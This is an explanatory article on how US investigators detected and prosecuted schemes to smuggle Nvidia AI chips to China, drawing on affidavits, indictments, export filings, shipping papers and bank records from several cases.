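# How investigators uncovered AI chip smuggling schemes in prosecuted cases

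## What court records show about how a case began

AI chip smuggling is the export, without the legally required licence, of processors used to train and run AI models. In US prosecutions, these are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia: the A100, H100, H200 and B200. Dealers sell them singly, on boards of eight, or inside finished servers from firms such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The United States restricts their export to China because the hardware that trains chatbots can also help design weapons or run surveillance systems. Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged at least six groups of people with illegally exporting this hardware to China, and Singapore and Taiwan have opened related cases.

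Much of what the public knows about how investigators found these schemes comes from papers that agents and prosecutors file in court. They write them to persuade a judge or a grand jury that someone broke the law, which they can do without explaining why they started looking. Readers who want to know how a case began therefore have to infer some of it from details included for that other purpose.

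### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports and investigates people who ship controlled goods without permission. *Criminal Complaint*, by BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025), traces the controls on AI chips to two rules. The first took effect on 7 October 2022 and restricted sales of advanced processors, and computers containing them, to China, including Hong Kong. BIS released the second on 25 October 2023, effective 17 November. It extended the controls to more Nvidia models, including some the company had developed for the Chinese market after the first rule.

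The rules, as Fox quotes them, cover a chip if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's "performance density" is at least 5.92. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. The H100 scores nearly 16,000. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to get the same power.

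Every controlled item also has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which depends on the form in which the chip is shipped. Fox puts a single A100 module under 3A090.a, H100 and H200 GPUs under 4A090.a, and a Supermicro server with A100 boards under 5A002.z. All of these goods needed a licence for export to China throughout the period he describes, which starts in November 2023.

They did not need a licence for everywhere else. In the scheme Fox investigated, the buyers allegedly claimed that the goods were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that required no licence. Sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared is called diversion, and it can make an illegal shipment look lawful when it leaves. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department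 announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need licences too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The schemes prosecuted so far come from before that change.

The main charge in these cases is violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with 10 for smuggling, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors can also charge people with lying in the Automated Export System (AES), the government database where exporters file Electronic Export Information (EEI). Exporters file EEI for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for licensed goods of any value.

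Whether a company had a licence is easy to prove, because BIS issues the licences and can check its records. Fox reports that nobody in his case had a licence or had applied for one. It is harder to prove where the chips were really going and what the defendant's state of mind was. For a criminal conviction under the 2018 act, prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted wilfully. A false address on a form does not establish that on its own, since the person who typed it may have believed it was correct.

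### Who investigates

BIS has its own criminal investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement. One of them, Fox, is based in San Antonio and worked on drug trafficking and money laundering for the Drug Enforcement Administration before joining in July 2024. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues smuggling of all kinds, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks cargo at the border and runs the AES. The FBI works on these cases through its counterintelligence division, which investigates the loss of sensitive technology to foreign states. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, investigates cases involving technology with military uses.

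The agencies nearly always work together. BIS and HSI offices in Dallas investigated the Houston case with FBI offices in New York and Washington, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. HSI, DCIS and BIS investigated the Tampa case. The prosecutors come from the local US attorney's office, usually with help from the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section in Washington. Press releases end with a list of everyone who took part, but the list doesn't show who had the first lead, so it is a poor guide to how a case began.

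### The six cases

The cases vary widely in size. In Tampa, the defendants allegedly bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled a property deal, and received about $3.9 million from China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, describes a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker who allegedly steered about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia. That sum is the amount the firm bought, although news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors said at least $510 million worth reached China, but that figure covers only a few weeks of spring 2025.

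The newest of the six cases concerns Greg Lui, whose company EarthMade Computer operated in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) reports that the alleged exports ran from 2023 to 2024, so the charges came about two years after the last of them. In Tampa, by contrast, prosecutors allege a conspiracy that was still running in the month of the arrests.

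Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, what follows is allegation.

| Case | Defendants | Federal district | Charges made public | Goods and value alleged | Status, with date last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang (company: ALX Solutions) | Central California | August 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, including H100s, worth tens of millions of dollars | Arrests in August 2025; later status not confirmed |
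| Tampa | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Middle Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers with H100s, and 50 H200s, stopped | All four under arrest (November 2025) |
| Houston | Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global; Benlin Yuan; Fanyue Gong | Southern Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s (Hsu) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, with Hsu's sentencing due on 18 February 2026; Yuan and Gong in custody (December 2025) |
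| Supermicro | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, Willy Sun; Shuwei Shao | Southern New York | March 2026; Shao in December 2026 | $2.5 billion in servers bought; at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives (December 2026) |
| EarthMade | Greg Lui | Central California | October 2026 | More than $300 million in servers | Under arrest (October 2026) |
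| Georgia | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Northern Georgia | Not confirmed | Nvidia technology; value not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The older cases have probably progressed. At the start of December 2026, EconoTimes, a small financial news site, reviewed five of the American prosecutions and reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. It did not say which cases the judgments or the decision came from. The judgments are very unlikely to come from the Supermicro case, because no defendant in it has been sentenced yet.

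The court docket shows that Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but the docket is the better authority on the date of the plea itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, Sun admitted four counts, one more than he faced in the March indictment. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw, the co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

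### What each document has to contain

A federal case often starts with a complaint and an attached affidavit, which is an agent's sworn statement of facts. A magistrate judge can approve an arrest if these show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. To convict, a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. On 28 November 2025, Fox swore his affidavit against Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and agents arrested Yuan the same day.

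Affidavits are the most useful court papers for learning how a case began. The agent recounts events with dates and places, and often explains how he knows each fact, but he chooses what to include. Fox says he means only to show probable cause, and that his affidavit "does not set forth all my knowledge, or the knowledge of others". For instance, he mentions at least $60 million in GPUs that a Houston company bought from one American supplier between October 2024 and May 2025. When the Department of Justice announced the case in December, it put Hsu's exports and attempted exports over the same months at $160 million or more. Fox did not need the larger number to get his warrant. An agent could leave out a tip from a chip company for the same reason, so its absence from an affidavit is very weak evidence that there was no tip.

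An indictment tends to be less help. It comes from a grand jury, which hears the prosecutors' evidence in private and also decides only whether there is probable cause. The federal rules of criminal procedure require a "plain, concise, and definite" statement of the essential facts of the offence, which don't include how an agent first heard about it. The Department of Justice's summary of the Tampa indictment, for example, covers two exports that delivered A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 and two that law enforcement "disrupted". It includes nothing about what drew agents to the third and fourth exports, or whether they knew about the first two while those were under way.

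Prosecutors can return to the grand jury for a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and may add defendants, charges or facts. They did this in the Supermicro case, where a court unsealed the new indictment on 8 December 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, who allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) identifies Megaspeed, which the March announcement had not named, as a Singapore-based company. Comparing the two versions shows what information is new, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether investigators learned it in the nine months between them or had known it all along and were now willing to make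 it public.

In a plea agreement, the defendant admits particular charges, usually in the hope of a lighter sentence, and accepts facts that support them. Those facts are then settled for him but remain allegations against everyone else. The agreement may also require him to help the government. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence for it, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Sun's terms were still undisclosed when Tom's Hardware published *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* two days after his plea, but EconoTimes later reported that he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

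The timing of a guilty plea can mislead readers about how an investigation began. Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and agents arrested Yuan seven weeks later and Gong a few days after that. This order makes it look as if Hsu gave up the other two, and he may have helped, but his plea cannot have started the investigation because, according to Fox, agents were already working on the scheme that May, five months earlier.

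Courts also keep records secret for a time to stop suspects from fleeing and to protect witnesses. Hsu's plea stayed secret for about two months. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) noted that on the day of the announcement, reporters still could not open many of the records in his case on the courts' online database.

### Trigger and proof

The court papers mix the trigger and the proof, which are useful to separate. The trigger is what first brought a scheme to investigators' attention, and the proof is the evidence they gathered afterwards that made it possible to bring charges.

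In an invented example, a bank employee in Ohio reports that a florist has received $2 million from Shenzhen. An agent investigates and finds that the florist has bought forty GPU servers. Freight records show that the servers were flown to Kuala Lumpur and then to Shenzhen, and her phone holds messages about how to avoid applying for a licence. The bank's report triggered the investigation, but the purchases, freight records and messages are the proof, and a prosecutor could base the whole indictment on them without mentioning the bank.

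If a clerk at the freight company had called the authorities first, the agent would still have found the $2 million, but later, as proof. The kind of evidence therefore does not show whether it started a case or helped prove it afterward. Hsu and his company, for example, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. It is unclear from the government's public account whether a bank reported the transfers or agents pulled the bank statements because they already suspected him.

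Dates can help narrow down how a case began if the reader separates when an event happened from when agents learned of it. Fox describes a load of GPUs that left a distribution centre on 14 March 2025 and reached a New York warehouse the next day, but nothing in the passage shows that anyone in government knew about the load in March. He cites shipping records for the arrival, and agents learned who had requested the storage only when they interviewed the warehouse company's representative in May.

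Fox writes that on or about 10 May, "agents investigating this scheme received information" about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. The wording shows that the investigation was already under way, although the tip is the first event in his summary of it. The tip led agents to the warehouse, but Fox does not say who gave it or what had prompted the investigation. He does rule out his cooperating witness, an employee of Yuan's company, as the trigger, because the witness talked only after law enforcement approached them.

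A similar check on the Supermicro case gives somewhat weaker evidence that a Commerce Department inspection did not trigger the investigation. The best-known evidence in the case is surveillance footage of men preparing fake servers the day before the inspection. EconoTimes dates the footage to 18 December 2025. In the Department of Justice's announcement on 8 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the government had been investigating "for over a year". Taken literally, that means the investigation began at least ten days before the footage, though ten days is a thin margin and officials do not always use such phrases precisely.

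Prosecutors say little about how a case began, sometimes because the answer would expose an informant or warn other suspects, and sometimes because the law forbids it. A bank that reports a suspicious transaction, for example, is not allowed to tell the customer. How a case began is more likely to come out when a defendant contests the charges, because he can challenge a search and force the government to justify it in open court. Most federal defendants plead guilty. Liaw has not, and EconoTimes gives his next court date as 3 May 2027.

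## Reports from chip and server companies

Companies that sell servers can question buyers before there is any shipment for customs officers to inspect. In the Georgia case, the purchases collapsed after the sellers asked questions. Prosecutors allege that Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng tried twice to buy Nvidia hardware for China from a Californian server maker, each time in the name of a company in Thailand. English ran an IT distributor in Georgia, and Kelly ran a systems and consulting business in New York. Zheng had a company in Hong Kong that "supposedly" sold fitness electronics, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

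The government's papers do not name the sellers. CRN, a trade publication for IT resellers, matched a model number on a purchase order to a Supermicro server. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", which leaves little doubt that Nvidia made the chips. Supermicro did not answer CRN's questions and faces no charge in the case.

### Two orders for Thailand

The three men began working together in about May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. In October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, saying he was acting for a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements.

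CRN also describes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers at $266,330 each, or $61,788,560 in total. It treats the order as part of the deal that English had started in October, so it may have been a first instalment, but the published accounts do not explain how the two orders are related.

In January 2024 English paid the server maker more than $20 million. In emails about an upcoming compliance review, he asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The company replied on 26 January, pointing out that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai customer copied in. It added that American companies could not freely sell to businesses headquartered in China.

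Nvidia also had to vet the order, because its chips were going into the servers. In early February its staff tried and failed to verify the end user, the organisation in Thailand that would run the servers. CRN reports that they told the server maker they were suspicious, after which it put the order on hold and refunded English.

English returned in April with a different Thai company. He asked for another 500 servers, according to the Department of Justice, and signed an End User Certification naming the new company as the user. (CRN reports that he asked for 500 H100 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 servers of the earlier model.) This deal also failed, but the department does not explain who stopped it or why.

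Prosecutors filed criminal complaints on 20 March 2026. Agents arrested Zheng two days later, and the other two men surrendered on 25 March. In May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

### Who told the government

Lucas (2026) writes in *'Do Not Mention China'* that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement. If so, their tip would be a clear example of a seller's report opening a case.

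Two other accounts of the court papers trace the allegations to an anonymous tipster instead. CRN, which obtained a copy of the charging document, reports that the tipster emailed BIS in early 2024, accusing English's company of "participating or attempting to participate in the transshipment" of controlled computer parts to China. The email included screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others about the server deal. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, dates the tip to late January and reports that it also went to the FBI. Agents checked that the businesses mentioned in the tip were real, then tried to reach the tipster, who seemed to live overseas. The tipster admitted having initially taken part in the scheme.

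A former participant is much more likely than Nvidia or Supermicro to have triggered the investigation. An employee of either company reporting a suspicious customer would hardly describe himself as a former participant. The dates also fit Lucas's account poorly, since an email in late January came before Nvidia's check failed in early February. Lucas does not date the companies' tip or say what they passed on, whereas CRN quotes the allegation itself.

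Lucas may still have heard something true. The charging document includes a redacted copy of the purchase order, and prosecutors quote the server maker's reply to English. The companies could have handed over those records, on their own initiative or when agents asked, but the records could also have come from the tipster's screenshots or a search of English's email. When the department announced the charges, a Homeland Security Investigations official credited a partnership with "industry". That description would fit a company that reported a crime or one that answered questions about it a year later.

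Whatever the companies supplied did not lead to charges quickly. Agents had the tip by early 2024, when any records of the refused order already existed. Prosecutors filed the complaints more than two years later, five weeks after border officers took Kelly's phone and found group messages about the plan. A failed check on a Thai customer justifies refusing a sale, but it does little to show that the buyer acted wilfully.

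### What sellers check and what they must report

The usual starting point is the end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. A buyer can lie on it, and English allegedly signed two false ones. The certificate is still useful because it commits the buyer to a specific claim that the seller can check and a prosecutor can later prove false.

A seller can test the claim by looking up whether the named user exists, what business it is in and whether it has a data centre with enough power for the machines. It can also ask the user directly about the order. If the user doesn't reply, the seller has only the buyer's word that the certificate is accurate, though this doesn't prove smuggling.

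BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that should prompt an exporter to ask more questions. Long-standing examples are a customer who is reluctant to discuss how it will use the product, a product that doesn't suit the customer's line of business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In May 2025 the bureau issued guidance on the diversion of AI chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) warns that companies face "meaningful exposure" if they have not updated their oversight of distributors and resellers to reflect that guidance. Both Georgia orders came before it, so the sellers were working from the older, more general list.

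Other companies in the supply chain, including exporters, freight forwarders and financial institutions, must also assess their own risks, according to a U.S. Department of Justice compliance note on cargo transport. A seller can still go ahead with a sale after seeing a red flag, but is supposed to resolve it first. Under the export regulations, a company can count as knowing about a violation if it was aware that one was highly probable and chose not to look.

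A seller that knows a buyer plans to break the rules must not proceed, but the regulations generally let it decide whether to tell BIS. Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to notify BIS when they have credible information that a chip has been diverted. Gerut lists it among several bills before Congress in spring 2026.

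A company that cancels a doubtful order without reporting it has usually done what the law requires. The buyer keeps his money and can try again with the same seller or another one. English came back with a new Thai name after only about two months. By then BIS had his name from the tipster, but in a case without a tipster, the authorities might have to depend on the companies to identify the buyer.

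Penalties do little to encourage companies to report suspicious customers. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over twelve months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. The largest she describes is $252 million against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, over shipments through a Korean subsidiary. A fine like that gives other companies a strong reason to turn suspicious customers away, but no similar reason to tell the government about each one.

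### Nvidia's claim about its own checks

An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the complaint in the Georgia case "shows that our due diligence process works well." In a later statement to Gerut, the company said its diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

This case gives some support to the claim about the process. English had signed the certificate and paid more than $20 million, and a company eager for the sale could have checked no further. Nvidia's staff tried to find the end customer, and as far as the public record shows, none of the servers left the country. The case gives less support to the claim about prosecutions, since the tip appears to have come from someone else.

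The alleged conspirators' carelessness may have made the scheme easier to detect. Days before a compliance review, they asked the server maker to copy in a man whose company was in China, and nobody from their supposed Thai customer appeared on the emails. A more careful group would have had someone in Bangkok ready to answer Nvidia's questions. It is unclear whether the server maker's worries prompted Nvidia to look harder or Nvidia would have made the same check anyway. CRN describes the vetting as a requirement of the purchase, which suggests it was at least partly routine.

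The one refused order in the Georgia complaint provides almost no evidence of how often Nvidia's checks work. The complaint would look the same whether Nvidia caught nine in ten smuggling attempts or one in ten, because it would not include the attempts Nvidia missed. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many orders passed review and later turned up in China, and the sellers themselves may not know that.

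### Lenovo's sales to Hao Global

At least one smuggler passed a large seller's review. Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston defendant who has pleaded guilty, bought through his own company, Hao Global, which The Wire China describes as a shell. According to his plea agreement, he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs for around $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In the related complaint against Fanyue Gong, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the network used straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else.

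Hsu's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Each board holds up to eight GPUs, so the order contained up to 480 chips. He told Lenovo's American compliance team that the boards were for a user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

In January 2025 he placed a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards, carrying 2,400 GPUs. He again named a false user, this time an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo agreed to split the order into three, starting with 32 boards in February. Those boards passed Lenovo's review, but BIS agents detained them in Atlanta when Hsu tried to export them.

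Lenovo told The Wire China that the transaction was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" and that Hsu had deceived it by falsifying his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It also said it had cooperated fully with the authorities. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo had taken part in the smuggling.

This defence is fairly persuasive for the October sale, because a Houston company was buying hardware for use in the United States and there was apparently no export for Lenovo to review. It is less persuasive for the January order. Lenovo may have been selling to an American company both times, but in January Hsu had told it that the chips were going to Thailand. The server maker in Georgia had been in much the same position a year earlier, when an American middleman ordered a large number of controlled chips for a Thai company. Somebody tried to verify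 the Thai company in the Georgia case, but The Wire China does not report whether anyone at Lenovo or Nvidia tried to verify the Thai company in Hsu's order.

Hao Global's history was another possible warning. The company was a new channel for tens of millions of dollars' worth of specialised hardware, and a shell company has little business of its own. But Lenovo's infrastructure division took in $17.7 billion in 2025, so even the full $160 million would have been less than one per cent of its sales. A buyer of that size would not have stood out in the accounts unless someone looked at Hao Global in particular.

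Nvidia's position is different because it mostly doesn't sell to the final customer. It told The Wire China that it sells primarily to well-known partners, who work with it to ensure that sales comply with the rules, and that it will act if it finds anyone shipping its products illegally. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that Nvidia could do everything right and not be to blame if a server builder did not. He told the magazine that the question for Lenovo is "should they have been doing better due diligence?"

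That defence of Nvidia weakens the company's other claim. If a partner's review decides whether a buyer like Hsu gets chips, a refusal that Nvidia took part in is poor evidence about the sales its partners handle alone.

### Why completed sales rarely reach the authorities this way

The purchases that sellers report to BIS will tend to be ones that failed, because a seller learns most about a customer while the order is still open. At that stage it can demand documents and hold the goods until it is satisfied, and anything suspicious enough to report will normally also make it refuse the sale. After delivery it loses most of that leverage, and it may have no reason to review the sale unless someone complains or asks questions.

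Sellers sometimes check on customers after a sale. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, relaying reports by Reuters and The Information, describes Nvidia asking large distributors to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia did this after the US government asked how the company's chips were reaching China, so even in this case the initial prompt came from outside the company.

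Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. This makes smuggled hardware less attractive, but it probably also means that the people running it never contact the company. Repair requests could otherwise expose smuggling, for example if a server in Shenzhen had the serial number of one that the paperwork had placed in Houston.

It is more awkward for a company to report a completed sale than a failed one. A seller that turned English away can pass on his emails and look diligent, but one that discovers it supplied Hsu has to explain why it believed him. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, but the company first has to decide to disclose the sale rather than hope nobody finds out.

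Some sellers are also accused of taking part in the schemes, and a compliance department that asks customers for certificates can still miss a colleague who is approving the orders. In Tampa, the defendants include Brian Raymond, who was allegedly among the vendors that supplied the GPUs, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors have also indicted a co-founder of Supermicro, and Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that the scheme "was not detected by the compliance function". In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged an Nvidia manager whom they call the "key figure" in authorising the release of GPUs, PBS reports.

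Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees in the Taiwanese case. This may be an exception to the pattern, since 74 servers in that case had already reached China, according to prosecutors. The statement does not make clear whether Supermicro went to the authorities first or helped them once they were investigating.

People further down the supply chain may be better placed to notice goods that have already left the seller. According to Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025), the lawyer Mike Huneke credits an employee of an American logistics company with speaking up in the Houston case, which allowed the government to put an undercover agent in the warehouse. Unlike a seller, that employee did not risk losing a sale by speaking up. Grunewald supports a bill that would let BIS pay whistleblowers a share of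 the resulting penalties.

Even a seller that tries to find out who its customer is buying for can see little of where the money comes from. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics firm called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of exactly the same amount on his second order. Lenovo received the payment from a company in Houston, and only someone with access to Hao Global's bank records could have connected it to Hong Kong.

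## Export filings, shipping papers and bank transfers

Federal agents can get bank records that a seller such as Lenovo never sees. They can also get the exporter's government filings and the papers that travelled with the goods. A smuggler can falsify any one of these records fairly easily, but making them all agree is harder because suppliers, freight companies and banks keep their own records, only some of which the smuggler controls.

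### What exporters have to declare

Exporters file Electronic Export Information (EEI), a form with a few dozen fields, in the government's Automated Export System (AES). The form identifies the exporter, the company abroad that will receive the goods, any company that will handle them on the way, and the country where they will supposedly end up. It also gives the carrier and the goods' description, tariff code, quantity and value. The filer enters either a licence number or a code meaning that the shipment needs no licence. For most controlled goods, the filer also enters the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

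An exporter can file the form itself, but often has a freight forwarder do it, a company that arranges transport and export paperwork. The forwarder mostly relies on what its customer tells it. For air cargo, the form must normally be filed at least two hours before departure. AES can reject a form with missing or incompatible entries, but it cannot check whether a box declared as adapters actually contains them. Customs officers can open a shipment, but most exports leave without an inspection.

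AES therefore does little to stop a determined liar. It is more useful afterwards, when agents can search it for everything a company has filed or for other shipments to the same recipient. Not filing is also risky for a smuggler because, as Fox notes, knowingly failing to file is a federal crime, just as filing false information is.

### "Adapters" for Toronto

In May 2025, agents working on the Houston case searched AES for a shipping company in New York. They probably had its name from a representative of a logistics firm, who told them on 10 May that pallets in a New Jersey warehouse were due to go there next. The shipping company had started declaring exports of "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" on 12 March and was still doing so two months later. In every filing, the company stated that the goods needed no licence, gave an air freight facility near Toronto's international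 airport as their final destination, and left the ECCN field blank.

This search cannot have started the investigation, because its results extend to 13 May and an undercover agent was inside the New Jersey warehouse on 12 May.

A blank ECCN is weak evidence on its own, though Fox describes it as a tactic for concealing what the goods are and a sign that they may be going somewhere else. Exporters can leave the field empty for many ordinary products, including real adapters, because those products are not on the government's control list. An H200 is on the list, and its exporter has to give the ECCN even when the destination needs no licence. The blank was consistent with the word "adapter", so it was wrong only if the boxes held something else, which agents could not tell from the form.

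The destination was odder, since an air freight facility has no obvious use for a two-month supply of adapters. It is also a little strange that the forms existed, because exporters normally don't have to file EEI for goods staying in Canada. The United States uses Canadian import data instead. Exporters do have to file if the goods are passing through Canada to another country. Fox does not raise this point, and some forwarders may file for every shipment to be safe. But if the New York company had treated Toronto as the real destination and relied on the exemption, agents might have found no record of the shipments in AES.

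The declared value could have been another clue, because Hsu paid Lenovo $180,000 for each H100 baseboard in his first order, far more than an adapter would cost. Fox does not report what values the shipping company declared.

### From Colorado to Hong Kong

On 16 May, agents went to the shipping company's offices. Employees told them that the paperwork listed the Canadian exports as adapters and that someone in Hong Kong had directed the shipments. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter, but the contact person on the shipping documents worked for a technology company in Shenzhen that supplies AI equipment.

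Agents who visited the Colorado address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company. They also found no valid bank account or business activity for it. A company without a bank account would have trouble collecting payment on invoices that name it as the seller.

Agents also reviewed the shipping company's bills of lading for 11 to 16 March. These are carrier's receipts that name the consignee, the party due to receive the goods. One bill covered three pallets of "adapter groups" and listed a Hong Kong logistics company as both the intermediate and the final consignee. That company is almost certainly Fortune Global, because Fox attributes to it the same $1.5 million payment that Hao Global received from Fortune Global. The invoice was for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group", supposedly sold by the Colorado company to the Hong Kong one.

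Smugglers can falsely name Toronto as the destination in an export filing, but at some point they have to tell a carrier where to take the goods. A bill of lading is therefore a better guide to the real destination than an export filing, at least until a second carrier takes over with new papers. Fox does not match this bill to a particular filing, but later in the affidavit he says the Canadian exports went on to Hong Kong.

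Nobody in government looked inside those three pallets. Fox writes that agents "believe" they contained GPUs because the description matched other loads in the scheme. He has good grounds for this, but they depend on what agents saw two months later in New Jersey, where workers were sticking Sandkyan labels over Nvidia's. Agents searched for the brand online and found no sign that it existed. A customs analyst reading the same invoice in March would have seen only an obscure brand of adapter.

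Details in BIS agent Christopher O'Neill's affidavit against Fanyue Gong strengthen the inference. Gong allegedly organised the relabelling through a group chat, and one job discussed there involved 30 units on three pallets. The units were apparently GPU baseboards, so 23 boards would easily fit on three pallets. At the price Hsu paid for his H100 boards, they would be worth about $4.1 million.

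O'Neill also links the chat to the freight papers through their shipping marks. The logistics firm gave agents copies of its delivery orders, which carried marks beginning with "SD". A work list photographed for the chat used marks in the same format. The orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents.

The Colorado address appeared again in June on the packing list for 85 GPUs in a different New Jersey warehouse. The supposed buyer this time was a company in Germany. The same Shenzhen employee had registered it at a German consulate in China, using his Chinese passport.

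After agents visited that warehouse, the papers changed. The goods were now going by air to Taiwan, with a Massachusetts retailer listed as the exporter. The commodity description was "Contactors Controller", which suggests a part for electrical switches, while the packing list and invoice listed "PCIE Modules", a broad term for computer components that can include GPUs. BIS stopped the shipment, and agents opened the boxes on 10 June and found 85 A100s. They could therefore prove what this shipment contained, but they never had the chance to open the three pallets in March.

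### The El Monte shipments

In the El Monte case, the government compares where a company sent its goods with who paid it. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, which opened shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* summarises the affidavit, which says investigators used export records, business records and company websites to identify a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies that supposedly received these goods had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

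Freight forwarders move other people's goods and have no reason to buy them, so it is normal that the forwarders paid ALX nothing. The department also mentions no payment from any customer in Singapore or Malaysia, which is stronger evidence. If the GPUs had been for a data centre in Johor, one would expect its owner, or a parent company or lender, to appear in ALX's accounts.

The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and falsely declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. The department's summary does not list Japan as a destination. The two countries Supermicro had on file therefore differed from the pair in the export records, while the bank records pointed to China.

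The Sun also describes a 2023 invoice for $28,453,855, made out to a customer in Singapore whom American officials later failed to find. The amount seems too high for 200 H100s. It comes to about $142,000 each, whereas Hsu paid roughly $22,500 per GPU in late 2024. The invoice may have covered other goods too, or the 200 "chips" may have been boards or servers holding several GPUs each. If they were, ALX obtained far more computing power than 200 GPUs would provide.

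Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories* reports that ALX told the government it was shipping ordinary video cards exempt from licensing. That would be a lie about an H100. But according to The Sun, prosecutors also accuse Geng and Yang of exporting GeForce RTX 4090s, which are gaming graphics cards that also needed a licence for China. "Video card" accurately describes a 4090, so a customs officer who opened the box would have found what the form described, and the important lie would have been about the destination.

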